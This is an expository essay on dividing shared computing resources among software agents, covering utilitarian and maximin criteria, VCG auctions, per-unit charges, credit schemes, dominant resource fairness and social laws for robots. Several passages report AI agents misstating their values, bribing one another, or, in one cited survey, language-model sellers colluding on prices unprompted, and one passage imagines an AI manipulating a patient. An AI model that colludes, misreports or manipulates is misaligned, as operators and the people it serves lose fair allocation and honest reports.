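The argument does not determine the weights w and v. *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists a further premise, impartiality, that makes them equal. Harsanyi thought he could do without this premise, as *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer's expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum when the number of people is fixed. Harsanyi considered this second argument more informative about the nature of morality, but he called the assumptions of the first "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994).

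Critics have disputed those assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention the economist Peter Diamond's objection to one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose a server has one free slot and two identical agents need it. Giving the slot to A and giving it to B are equally good outcomes, so by the second premise tossing a coin is no better than giving it to A. Yet many people think the toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that having had a fair chance is part of the loser's outcome, but then utility has to cover more than who gets the slot.

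Amartya Sen raised a different doubt. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), he considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics because the utility numbers describe how individuals rank risky prospects and may not measure how well off anyone is. In the pool example, suppose that each agent's owner judges risks by the logarithm of the yield, so that a rise from 6 to 12 counts for as much as a rise from 12 to 24. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the yields, so Harsanyi's theorem would favour the largest product of yields rather than the largest sum.

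### Sum, product and minimum

The product of the agents' payoffs is called Nash welfare, after John Nash, who used a product in his theory of bargaining. The maximin criterion favours the outcome with the largest minimum payoff. When the three agents in the pool are identical, both criteria select draws of 2 each, while any division of the 6 units maximises the sum of payoffs.

The criteria separate when the agents differ. Suppose that agent 1 values its yield twice as much as agents 2 and 3 value theirs, perhaps because its jobs are more urgent. The payoffs are then

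2x₁(12 − X), x₂(12 − X) and x₃(12 − X).

Moving a unit from agent 2 or 3 to agent 1 raises the sum of the payoffs without changing the total draw X, so the sum is highest when agent 1 receives the entire draw. The sum is then 2X(12 − X), which is highest at X = 6.

The product of the payoffs is 2x₁x₂x₃(12 − X)³. The factor of 2 scales the product equally for every outcome, so it cannot affect which outcome is best. For a given total X, the product is largest when the three draws are equal, and the best total is again 6.

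The minimum payoff is highest when all agents' payoffs are equal, because otherwise moving units to the worst-off agent would raise the minimum. Agent 1 then needs only half as many units as each of the others.

| Criterion | Draws | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 2, 2, 2 | 24, 12, 12 | 48 | 3,456 | 12 |
| Minimum | 1.2, 2.4, 2.4 | 14.4, 14.4, 14.4 | 43.2 | 2,986 | 14.4 |

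The total draw is 6 in every row, so what counts as waste is the same under all three criteria, but whether agent 2 may draw 2 units is not. The sum criterion forbids it, because if agent 1 is drawing 6, the sum falls from 72 to 56. The product criterion requires it. Under a strict maximin criterion, agent 2 should draw 2.4, because a draw of 2 would lower its own payoff to 12.8, the smallest of the three.

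Agents that follow act utilitarianism can reach the outcome in the first row by changing their draws one at a time. If they start with draws of 2 each, agent 1 should raise its draw to 3, which increases the sum from 48 to 50. Agent 2 should then draw nothing, which increases the sum to 56. Every agent passes the test only when the draws are 6, 0 and 0.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, where some people may be harmed for the benefit of others. In the first row of the table, agents 2 and 3 lose everything they would have had under equal draws, and agent 1's 72 does not compensate them.

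A utilitarian can reply that the sum does not represent the good of some larger being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle as expressing ethical individualism, since it makes moral evaluation depend only on how good things are for individuals. Harsanyi rejected appeals to the interests of a "superindividual state". On this view, giving agent 1 the pool treats the agents as separate and counts them equally, and agent 1 receives it because it has more to gain.

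This reply answers the charge that utilitarians believe in a collective person, but it leaves agents 2 and 3 with nothing. A stronger reply uses Harsanyi's observer. An owner with an equal chance of being in each of the three positions could expect 72/3 = 24 under a rule that maximised the sum, 48/3 = 16 under one that maximised the product and 14.4 under one that maximised the minimum. If owners had to agree on a rule before they knew whose jobs would be urgent, each could therefore expect the most from maximising the sum.

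Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, but he denied that they should assign probabilities to the positions and average. He thought they should protect themselves against the worst position, since they would be choosing the terms of their whole lives. He applied this reasoning to the basic institutions of a society and to goods such as income and opportunity, so it does not imply that a server should use maximin for every request. The utilitarian reply is convincing if different agents have the urgent jobs from hour to hour, because an agent that gets nothing now can get everything later. It is much weaker if agents 2 and 3 always have the less urgent jobs.

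Compensation could also settle the matter. If agent 1 can transfer part of its payoff, it could give 24 to each of the others and keep 24. Compared with equal draws, agent 1 would be no worse off and the others would have twice as much. But the first row ranks higher by sum whether or not agent 1 transfers anything.

### Comparing payoffs between agents

The example assumes that agent 1's payoffs are on the same scale as the others'. Expected utility theory leaves the unit of each individual's scale arbitrary, so agent 1's owner could halve all its numbers and still describe its preferences just as accurately. Every division of the 6 units would then have the same sum of payoffs, and the minimum payoff would be highest when each agent draws 2. Only the product would give the same answer as before.

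The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and traces it to neoclassical economics. It notes that most social choice theorists have since moved beyond the negative interpretations of Arrow's work.

Utilitarians defend comparisons of welfare between people in several ways. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest increase a person can notice. If this increment is the unit, one can count units across people. According to Nebel, John Broome argues that people already make such comparisons when they judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another. Harsanyi's theorem then shows how to derive a common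 scale from these judgements. Harsanyi treated these comparisons as partly a matter of evidence. He argued that if two people show no observable difference, it would be bad inductive reasoning to assume that one of them gets more satisfaction from the same things.

These answers work better for people than for software. Nothing suggests that a program running jobs on a server notices increments of happiness, and a developer can multiply its payoffs by ten without changing its behaviour. One therefore has to compare the benefits to the people the agents serve. Operators usually do this by asking how much money each owner would pay. Money provides a common unit, but an owner may offer twice as much because they are richer, not because they would benefit more.

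Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects on Kantian grounds to treating human aims as preferences to satisfy, however one compares those preferences. Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear, although she knows she needs it. An AI system designed to satisfy her preferences might decide that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. Wright thinks the system should first respect her decision and then help her overcome her fear. The objection is strongest where an agent infers what a person wants from behaviour, and weak where an owner has stated what a faster job is worth.

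### Private information

An operator often has to ask the agents how much they value the resource, and they may not answer honestly. Suppose the operator of the pool maximises the sum of the reported payoffs and charges nothing. Agent 2 would get nothing if it reported honestly, but if it claims to value its yield three times as much as it does, it gets all 6 units and a true payoff of 36. The other agents can exaggerate too, and the pool then goes to whichever makes the largest claim.

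Maximin instead gives agents a reason to understate their payoffs. If agent 2 claims to value its yield half as much as it does, the operator gives it about 3.4 units to bring its reported payoff level with the others', and its true payoff rises from 14.4 to about 20.6. Under the product criterion, neither overstating nor understating payoffs by a constant factor changes the allocation, because multiplying one agent's reported payoffs by a constant doesn't affect which outcome has the largest product. Agents may still gain from other lies, such as misstating which resources they need.

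### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

A mechanism is a procedure that turns the agents' reports or actions into an allocation and, sometimes, payments. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It selects the outcome with the largest sum of reported payoffs and charges each agent for the loss that its report causes the others:

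agent i's payment = (the most the others could get in total if agent i's report were zero) − (what the others get in the chosen outcome).

Payoffs must be in money, so that an agent's final result is its payoff minus its payment. In the pool with honest reports, agent 1 gets all 6 units, for a payoff of 72. Agents 2 and 3 get 0, but could get 36 between them if agent 1's report were zero, so agent 1 pays 36 − 0 = 36 and keeps 72 − 36 = 36. Agents 2 and 3 each pay nothing, because the other two agents would get 72 in total with or without that agent's report.

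If agent 2 now exaggerates threefold, it still gets all 6 units, which are worth 36 to it. But it has to pay the 72 that the others could have had without it, so it ends up with −36.

Reporting truthfully is also an agent's best strategy in the general case. The second part of the formula credits the agent with the other agents' reported payoffs. Its final result is therefore its own payoff plus everyone else's reported payoffs, minus an amount that its own report cannot change. If the agent reports its true payoffs, the mechanism maximises this total, so a false report cannot improve the agent's result. This is true whatever the others report, so the agent does not have to guess what they will do.

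VCG thus puts the utilitarian sum into practice among selfish agents, but it does not make the division fairer. The operator must also decide what to do with the payment. Suppose the operator promises to split agent 1's 36 equally between the other two. Each then gets 18, which is more than the 12 it would have had with equal draws. But agent 2's report now affects how much agent 2 receives. If it claims to value its yield 1.9 times as much as it does, the payment rises to 1.9 × 36 = 68.4, and agent 2 gets 34.2.

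The problem is worse when the agents are equal. With draws of 2 each, every agent's presence reduces the other two's combined yield from 36 to 24, so each pays 12, which is its whole yield. The outcome is efficient, but the operator takes everything, whereas the agents would have had 9 each if nobody had managed the pool. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, in general, no mechanism can choose the outcome with the largest sum, make honesty always optimal and return all the money to the agents. A company that sells access to its own servers may not mind keeping the money, but agents that own a resource in common would object to losing it.

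### A charge for each unit

An operator that knows how much harm each unit does can use a simpler method. Return to equal values and suppose that each agent pays 4 per unit drawn. If the other two draw t between them, an agent that draws x gets

x(12 − t − x) − 4x = x(8 − t − x).

Under the charge, an agent's best draw is (8 − t)/2, where t is the total the other two agents draw. All three agents can follow this formula only if each draws 2, which gives t = 4 and (8 − 4)/2 = 2. The charge therefore makes the best common outcome a Nash equilibrium.

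The right charge is 4 per unit because an extra unit costs the other two agents 4 in total when everyone draws 2. With n agents in the pool, the charge would be 6(n − 1)/n per unit. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same principle for agents built on large language models (LLMs). Customers who compete for the memory of a provider's processors delay one another, so the price should make agents take that congestion into account.

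Each agent pays 8 of its yield of 12 and is left with 4, so the agents are better off than in the uncontrolled equilibrium only if they get the money back. If each agent gets a third of all the revenue, it recovers a third of every charge it pays, so the effective charge per unit falls to 8/3 and each agent draws about 2.33. If instead each agent gets half of what the other two pay, its own draw does not affect its refund. All three then draw 2, the refunds use all the revenue, and each agent keeps 12.

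This works only because the operator already knows the agents' values. Suppose that agent 1 again values its yield twice as much and that the operator wants the outcome with the largest sum. No single charge will produce that outcome, because agent 1 draws 6 on its own only if the charge is zero, but agents 2 and 3 stay out only if it is at least 6.

### Collusion and computation

VCG protects against lying by one agent, but not by a group. If agent 1 pays 10 each to agents 2 and 3 to report that the pool is worth nothing to them, its VCG payment falls from 36 to 0. It ends up with 52 instead of 36, the other two get 10 each instead of nothing, and the operator loses its revenue. Agent 1 has to bribe both, because either one could use the whole pool, so a truthful report from one would keep the payment at 36.

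Agents may also collude without anyone planning it. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This evidence comes from price setting, not VCG auctions, but it makes it risky to assume that bidding agents will act independently.

VCG also has to find the outcome with the largest sum exactly, which may take too long when jobs need several resources at once. An operator might then use a quick approximate method. But an agent's final result under VCG rises and falls with that sum, so if the method misses the best outcome, an agent may gain from a false report that leads the method to a better one.

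In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. In their model, AI agents buy services that depend on other services, such as an alert system that needs both street cameras and a model in the cloud. Each underlying resource supports a set of the services that agents buy directly. If any two of these sets are separate or nested one inside the other, a simple method that gives priority to the most valuable requests finds the exact optimum. If two sets partly overlap, the method can miss it. In simulations, a single partial overlap led to an inexact allocation in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load, whereas allocations without such overlaps were always exact. Honest reporting was no longer optimal where the allocation was inexact. Lovén and colleagues propose intermediaries that package the underlying resources and offer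 agents a simpler choice without partial overlaps. This restores exactness, but the market then admits fewer jobs.

### An auction for language-model requests

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a VCG auction for a queue of requests to a language model. Providers already sell priority, but usually in two or three classes at fixed prices. Here, each user bids an amount for moving a request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving it halfway is treated as worth half that amount.

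The order of the queue affects speed as well as priority. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse its work on that text as long as that work is still in memory. Serving an unrelated request in between may displace it. The auction therefore arranges the requests in a tree by their shared beginnings and finishes each branch before it starts another. Bids determine only the order of the branches, and the branch with the highest average bid goes first.

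Suppose requests A and B share a beginning and have bids of 6 and 0, while an unrelated request C has a bid of 4. The average for A and B is 3, so the order is C, A, B. C gets its full value of 4 and A gets half of its 6, for a total of 7. If C's bid were 0, A would go first and get 6. C's presence therefore reduces A's value by 3, so C pays 3. The order A, C, B would be worth 8, but it would separate A from B.

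Harris and colleagues found that they could not calculate a user's payment by removing that user's requests, because this changes the tree and would sometimes require the provider to pay users. Instead, they kept the requests in the tree and set the user's bids to zero. They also found a fast way to compute all the payments without working out a new schedule for each user.

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one graphics processor. Compared with an equally fast ordering that ignored bids, it raised total value by 12 to 18.6% when the values of different requests were unrelated, and by up to 100% when they were related. The auction reached only about 80% of the total value achieved by sorting purely by bid, but sorting that way made the average wait for a response up to 12 times as long. The experiment used artificial values and assumed that every bidder was honest, so it measures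 how the schedule affects total value and waiting time, not whether real customers would bid truthfully. They leave protection against collusion to future work.

Budgets weaken the case for honest bids, because a user who bids the full value of every request may run out of money before the important ones arrive. Harris and colleagues therefore add a bidding program that scales down all of a user's bids when spending runs ahead of the budget. When several users ran such programs, total value fell by about 10% on average, because requests from users with tight budgets lost priority to less valuable ones.

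To bid accurately, even an honest agent has to know what a resource is worth to it. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports that language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, so simply asking them for a bid does not work. *IEMAS* (2026) avoids the problem by having the platform predict cost, delay and quality before it runs an auction, which makes the quality of the auction depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

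*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that VCG fails for language models whose preferences depend on their prompts, because under some prompts a false report does better than an honest one. The standard proof still holds for any fixed set of values. A false report can do better only if a prompt shapes the values the agent reports but the result is judged by different values. The agent's owner could avoid this by writing the values down and having the agent bid them. The claim is a good reason to be careful about whose values an agent reports, but it does not refute VCG.

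### Credits in place of money

Many agents have no money of their own, and an organisation may not want its departments' agents to spend real money on a shared server. One solution is an artificial currency. In *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), each agent starts with credits in proportion to its fair share, and in every round the highest bidder gets the resource and pays its bid. The credits are worthless outside the auction, so an agent has good reason to spend them in the rounds that matter most to it. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for converting a mechanism that uses money into one that uses credits. In the converted mechanism, an agent has to report zero once its budget is too low to cover the largest possible payment.

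A fixed stock of credits eventually runs out. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes systems that return payments to the users, so the average number of credits stays the same and the auctions can continue indefinitely. *Credit Fairness* (2026) discusses a scheme in which agents earn credits by lending the unused part of their share and lose credits by borrowing from others.

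Credits show which rounds an agent cares about most, but not whether it cares more than another agent overall. Doubling the value agent 1 places on the resource in every round does not change its best way of spending a fixed budget. In this respect credits resemble the product more than the sum. They remove the need to compare agents, but they cannot direct the resource to an agent whose needs are greater in every round.

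### Dominant resource fairness

Computing jobs usually need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to divide them without money. Their slides on the method give real examples of why honesty matters. One company had separate quotas for two kinds of task, and users who found one quota too low disguised their tasks as the other kind. Another gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, so some users ran pointless loops to qualify.

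An agent's dominant resource is the one of which it has the largest share, and that share is its dominant share. The method applies maximin to dominant shares. Whenever resources are free, the next task to run comes from the agent with the smallest dominant share.

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so CPUs are its dominant resource. If user 1 runs 3 tasks and user 2 runs 2, each has a dominant share of 2/3.

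| | Tasks | CPUs | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 GB | 12/18 = 2/3 |
| User 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 GB | 6/9 = 2/3 |
| Total used | 5 | 9 of 9 | 14 of 18 GB | |

No CPUs are left, so neither user can run more tasks without the other running fewer. Both run more than they would if each had half of the cluster. With 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB each, user 1 could run 2.25 tasks and user 2 could run 1.5, assuming that tasks are divisible. Dominant resource fairness guarantees that every user can run at least as many tasks as it could with an equal share of the cluster.

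A more obvious rule, equalising the sum of each user's shares of CPUs and memory, lacks this guarantee. In a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory, suppose user 1 needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB per task and user 2 needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. User 1 ends up with 43% of each resource and would have been better off with its own half of the cluster.

*Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) argues that the operator should instead maximise the product of the users' numbers of tasks, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, this gives user 1 about 4.1 tasks and user 2 about 1.6. It uses all the CPUs and memory, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB idle.

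Under the product rule, however, a user can gain by lying about its needs. If user 2 falsely claims to need 2 GB per task, user 1's allocation falls to 3.6 tasks and user 2's rises to 1.8. Ghodsi and colleagues find the same gain in a market where users start with equal shares and trade, which here leads to the same allocations as the product rule. Under dominant resource fairness, the false claim changes nothing, because CPUs are still user 2's dominant resource and still run out first. More generally, a user can never run more tasks by lying about its needs under dominant resource fairness.

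Dominant resource fairness ignores how much each user values its tasks, so it cannot favour urgent jobs. It also assumes that a task needs fixed amounts of each resource and that reserving them fully protects it. But in the pool every extra job slows down all the others, so a share of the units doesn't guarantee any particular speed.

### Fairness measured by delay

Language-model agents slow one another down in the same way. An agent sends a series of requests, each of which may depend on the previous answer, so small delays accumulate over a task. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that a system can treat individual requests fairly and still treat agents unfairly. They measure an agent's slowdown by dividing the time its requests take on the shared system, including waiting, by the time they would take if the agent had the system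 to itself.

Every agent is slow when the system is busy, so normalised slowdown compares the processor time each agent gets with what it would get under equal sharing. Suppose four agents share two processors throughout, which entitles each to half a processor. A task that would take 10 minutes alone should then take 20. If it takes 30, the agent was entitled to 15 minutes of processor time and got 10, so its normalised slowdown is 15/10 = 1.5. A value above 1 means the agent got less than its equal share.

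The Duru scheduler gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind. It aims to reduce the slowdown at the 99th percentile, the level that only the worst-treated 1% of agents exceed, a goal close to a maximin criterion. In tests with three language models and records of real agents' requests, it reduced this slowdown by 44.4% on average. It completed between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work as the comparison systems, so greater fairness sometimes reduced efficiency and sometimes improved it.

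Duru estimates slowdown from what it observes instead of asking agents for their values, so agents can't exaggerate them. The equal share belongs to a whole task, so if an agent creates ten helpers, they divide its share. This removes the advantage a firm in the pool could gain by adding agents, though a firm could still try to present one task as several. Like dominant resource fairness, the measure counts a minute's delay to an urgent task the same as a minute's delay to an equally long task that could have waited until the next day.

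## Fixed rule systems

Under a fixed rule system, agents follow existing rules without recalculating their effects, whereas auctions and schedulers such as Duru recalculate what each agent gets whenever demand changes. Fixed rules can have conditions. "Stop if another robot is within a metre" leads to different actions at different moments, but the robot only has to check its distance, not estimate whether stopping makes anybody better off. Whoever wrote the rule may have made that estimate once, for every robot that follows it.

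In *Rule Consequentialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), the philosopher Brad Hooker (not the Hooker of Hooker and Kim) gives four reasons why even people who care only about good consequences should not calculate them case by case. They often lack the information. Getting it may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially in a hurry or when their own interests are involved. Finally, people may stop trusting one another if they know that others will break a promise whenever doing so seems to have better consequences. Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in this way, but David Lewis and Peter Singer disagreed.

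The first three reasons apply directly to software. An agent can compare its draw with a limit in one step, without knowing anything about the other agents. Auditing is also easy, because an inspector needs only the agent's log and the limit. To check whether a draw maximised total welfare, the inspector would have to reconstruct what every other agent was drawing and what the agent could have known about those draws.

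Fixed rules also help agents coordinate. Robots avoid head-on collisions if they all keep right or all keep left. Neither side is inherently better, so a robot that calculates which side to take has no reason to pick one until it knows what the others will do. A fixed rule gives all of them the same side in advance.

### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians choose rules by their effect on total welfare and then judge actions by those rules. Rule consequentialists do the same but may also count other goods, such as fairness. According to Hooker, George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that people should frame moral rules with the good of mankind as their guide, but follow the rules directly in practice.

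Hooker distinguishes partial from full rule-consequentialism. On the partial version, agents use rules to make decisions, but an act is still wrong if some alternative would have done more good. On the full version, the rules also determine which acts are wrong. Suppose the best rule for the pool is a limit of 2 units, and an agent draws 4, which happens to raise the total yield. The agent acted wrongly on the full version. On the partial version, it decided badly but did nothing wrong.

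The best set of rules depends on how much good comes from following it and how much is lost in getting people to accept it. In Hooker's example, a simple code A has a value of *n* once people accept it, and a more demanding code B has a value of *n* + 5. Teaching A reduces this value by 1 and teaching B reduces it by 7, so A is better overall, with a net value of *n* − 1 against *n* − 2 for B. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it violates the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. If two codes tie, he favours the one closer to conventional morality, because large changes tend to have unexpected bad effects. In a country that drives on the right, this is a reason for pavement robots to keep right.

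Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up payoffs, was also a leading rule utilitarian. In one of his arguments, his impartial observer, who could turn out to be anyone, chooses a moral code. Another concerns how a rule affects people's expectations. For example, if an agent can count on the others to draw 2 units each, it can predict that its own 2 units will yield 12, and its owner can plan on that figure.

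Hooker prefers a third argument, that rule consequentialism gives an impartial justification for rules that already seem right, such as those against stealing and breaking promises. This argument does not assume that only consequences matter. It is less helpful in choosing rules for a server, since few people have firm moral convictions about how many jobs an agent may run.

### The collapse objection and rule worship

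David Lyons gave the best-known objection to rule utilitarianism in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). He argued that it collapses into act utilitarianism, because any rule that sometimes gives a worse result could be improved by adding an exception. Suppose the rule for the pool is "draw 2", but the other two agents draw only 1 each. Total welfare is then highest if the third agent draws 4, so a better rule would seem to be "draw 2, or 4 if the others draw 1 each". With every such exception added, the rule becomes "draw whatever brings the total to 6", which is what act utilitarianism already required.

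According to Oxford University Press' *Study Questions* on an essay by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, Smart argued that adding a single rule to the code, "act optimifically" (do whatever has the best results), turns the theory into act utilitarianism.

In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule Consequentialism*, Hooker argues that the theory ranks codes by the effects of teaching and accepting them as well as obeying them. If a ban on stealing had many exceptions, people would be tempted to decide that one applied to them, and others would feel less sure that their property was safe. A long code is also hard to teach. The best code is therefore fairly simple, and it will sometimes require an act that does less good than an alternative.

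This reply depends on facts about people, and it is weaker for machines. A programmer can easily copy a thousand exceptions to a thousand robots, and a simple program is not subject to temptation. If the difficulty of teaching rules were the only obstacle, the best set of rules for machines would be much longer than the best set for people, and closer to act utilitarianism.

The pool example suggests a reply that does not depend on human psychology. Suppose that each of the three agents draws 1 and can see what the others draw. Following the fully amended rule, each raises its own draw to 4 to bring the total to 6. Because they all do so at the same moment, the total is 12 and everyone gets nothing, even though each agent had accurate information and calculated correctly. A plain limit of 2 would have given them 12 each. The amended rule works only if the agents take turns or if another rule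 determines which one should move.

Critics say that if rule consequentialism avoids collapse, it becomes incoherent, because it aims at the most good yet can forbid the act that would do the most good. Hooker answers that the theory has no such overriding aim. It claims that consequences alone determine which rules are best, and that these rules determine which acts are wrong. Someone can accept both claims because they want to act in a way they can defend impartially. He admits that this answer is less convincing if the argument for the theory started from a commitment to good consequences. An operator who adopts a limit only because it raises total yield starts from such a commitment, and the partial version of the theory fits them better.

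Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, called it "superstitious rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery. In a case like his garden-watering example, a town bans watering during a drought, everyone else obeys, and one resident could save a garden with a few buckets of water that nobody would miss. An act utilitarian would permit the watering if it did no harm.

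Hooker answers the charge of rule worship by saying that the best code includes a rule to prevent disaster, even when that means breaking other rules. This still differs from act utilitarianism, which would break a rule for any gain, however small. A dying garden is probably not a disaster, but an agent that needs 4 units of the pool for a minute to keep a hospital's alarms running has a much better case. Copp (2020), in *The Rule Worship and Idealization Objections Revisited and Resisted*, thinks a satisfactory answer to Smart needs more than this. He would treat rule consequentialism as a theory about the point of morality, which can be used to judge between act consequentialism and its rivals instead of competing with them.

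Hooker concedes that the threshold for a disaster is vague. People can live with some vagueness, but a program needs a definite condition. If the designer lets each agent decide what counts as a disaster, the agent must again predict consequences, and its owner has a reason to make it classify events as disasters often. The designer could instead limit the exception to jobs that a person has registered as emergencies beforehand. This keeps the rule fixed but excludes any emergency that nobody foresaw.

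### Social laws for artificial agents

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked how designers could find good rules for machines. They considered a planned building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not foresee every interaction among the robots, and would have to start again whenever somebody added one. Without common rules, the robots would have to negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, at almost every step. A social law, such as keeping to the right of the path, removes most of these conflicts in advance and leaves the rest to the individual programmers.

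Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition under which that action is forbidden. The designer also chooses focal states, which are situations that agents may need to move between, such as being at a particular shelf. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a lawful plan that is certain to reach the second, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

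A law can fail this test by being too loose or too strict. If robots may drive anywhere, no plan is certain to succeed, because another robot may always get in the way. If the law forbids all movement, robots never collide, but none can reach its destination. Each prohibition makes other agents more predictable but also removes some of an agent's own options.

Usefulness is a condition of coexistence, since it requires that each agent be able to pursue its goals while all the others pursue theirs under the same law. It differs from joint performance because it takes the agents' goals into account. Joint performance allows a limit of 4 units each in the pool, even though every agent's yield is zero if all three draw that much. Suppose that each agent's goal is a yield of at least 12. Under an equal limit of c units, with c no greater than 3, the worst that the other two can lawfully do is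 to draw c each. The agent's best response is to draw c as well, and it gets

c(12 − 3c) = 12 − 3(c − 2)².

This reaches 12 only when c = 2. Under a limit above 3, the agent is sure of less than 9. Therefore, 2 is the only equal limit useful for this goal.

If the goal is only 9, every limit from 1 to 3 is useful. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing the useful law that restricts agents least, so that they can adapt when their abilities or aims change. The least restrictive of these limits is 3, which leads the agents to the Nash equilibrium. How good the least restrictive law is therefore depends on the goals the designer starts from.

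### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz demonstrate the idea with robots on an *n*-by-*n* grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot moves one square at a time, and restarting after a stop takes extra time and energy.

The first traffic law makes all the robots on a grid follow one closed loop that passes through every square. The robots need no sensors and never collide. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. Because the law fixes every movement, it leaves the programmers nothing to plan.

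The second law is for robots that can see the squares next to them. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and robots on columns win ties. In the blocks between the streets, robots follow a prescribed route and sometimes have to wait. If the grid is large and has few robots for its size, a trip that would take a robot *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n*, whatever the others lawfully do. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. Each robot still chooses where to go and in what order.

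For more crowded grids, where the number of robots is proportional to *n*, another law guarantees that a robot reaches any square within 4*n* steps, or 400 steps on the 100 by 100 grid. Robots need no sensors to follow it, but one with several errands may have to go round several times. Shoham and Tennenholtz also find that if robots can restart quickly, a law without the long waits lets them finish in close to the time they would take alone. Improving the robots' acceleration might therefore help more than giving them sophisticated communication.

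### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand and proved that the general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law reasonably fast, but nobody knows a method that finds one fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a law is hard because prohibitions interact. One agent's action may succeed only if the law forbids a second action that another plan needs. Thirty possible prohibitions can be combined in more than a billion ways.

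The problem becomes manageable in special cases, such as when a robot can be described by a few components (for example, its location, its orientation and the position of its arm) and only a few laws affect each one. A slow search may also be acceptable because designers do it once, before the robots start work. A designer who already has a candidate law, such as keeping right, can check it without simulating every journey.

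Computing the agents' actions directly removes the freedom that social laws preserve. Timm and Botha (2022), in *Synthesis of Cost-Optimal Multi-Agent Systems for Resource Allocation*, use a program to compute a joint strategy that gets every agent the resources it needs by its deadline. In their example, three agents share three types of resource, with prices of 1, 2 and 3. One successful schedule costs 10. The cheapest costs 7, because one agent waits a step and reuses what another has released. A social law would not usually produce this saving, because it does not specify when one agent should wait for another. But computing the schedule requires knowing every agent's goals in advance, while the traffic laws still work when a robot's destination changes mid-journey.

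Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents obey the law and that the group's membership is known. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when agents have different designers, following some laws may be irrational for them. Changes in membership cause problems even if every agent obeys.

### A limit when the number of agents changes

A limit of 2 units is ideal when exactly three agents share the pool. For other numbers of agents, *n*, the table shows what each agent gets under a fixed limit of 2, no limit, and a limit of 6/*n*.

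| Agents | Limit of 2 | No limit | Limit of 6/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.76 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |

With two agents, the limit of 2 gives each 2 × 8 = 16, but each could get 3 × 6 = 18 if both drew 3. Without a rule, each would draw 4 and also get 4 × 4 = 16. With five agents, the limit has no effect, because self-interested agents already draw only 12/6 = 2 units each. The total draw is then 10, and each gets 2 × 2 = 4 instead of a possible 7.2. The fixed limit improves on having no rule only with three or four agents, and it cuts a single agent's yield by almost half.

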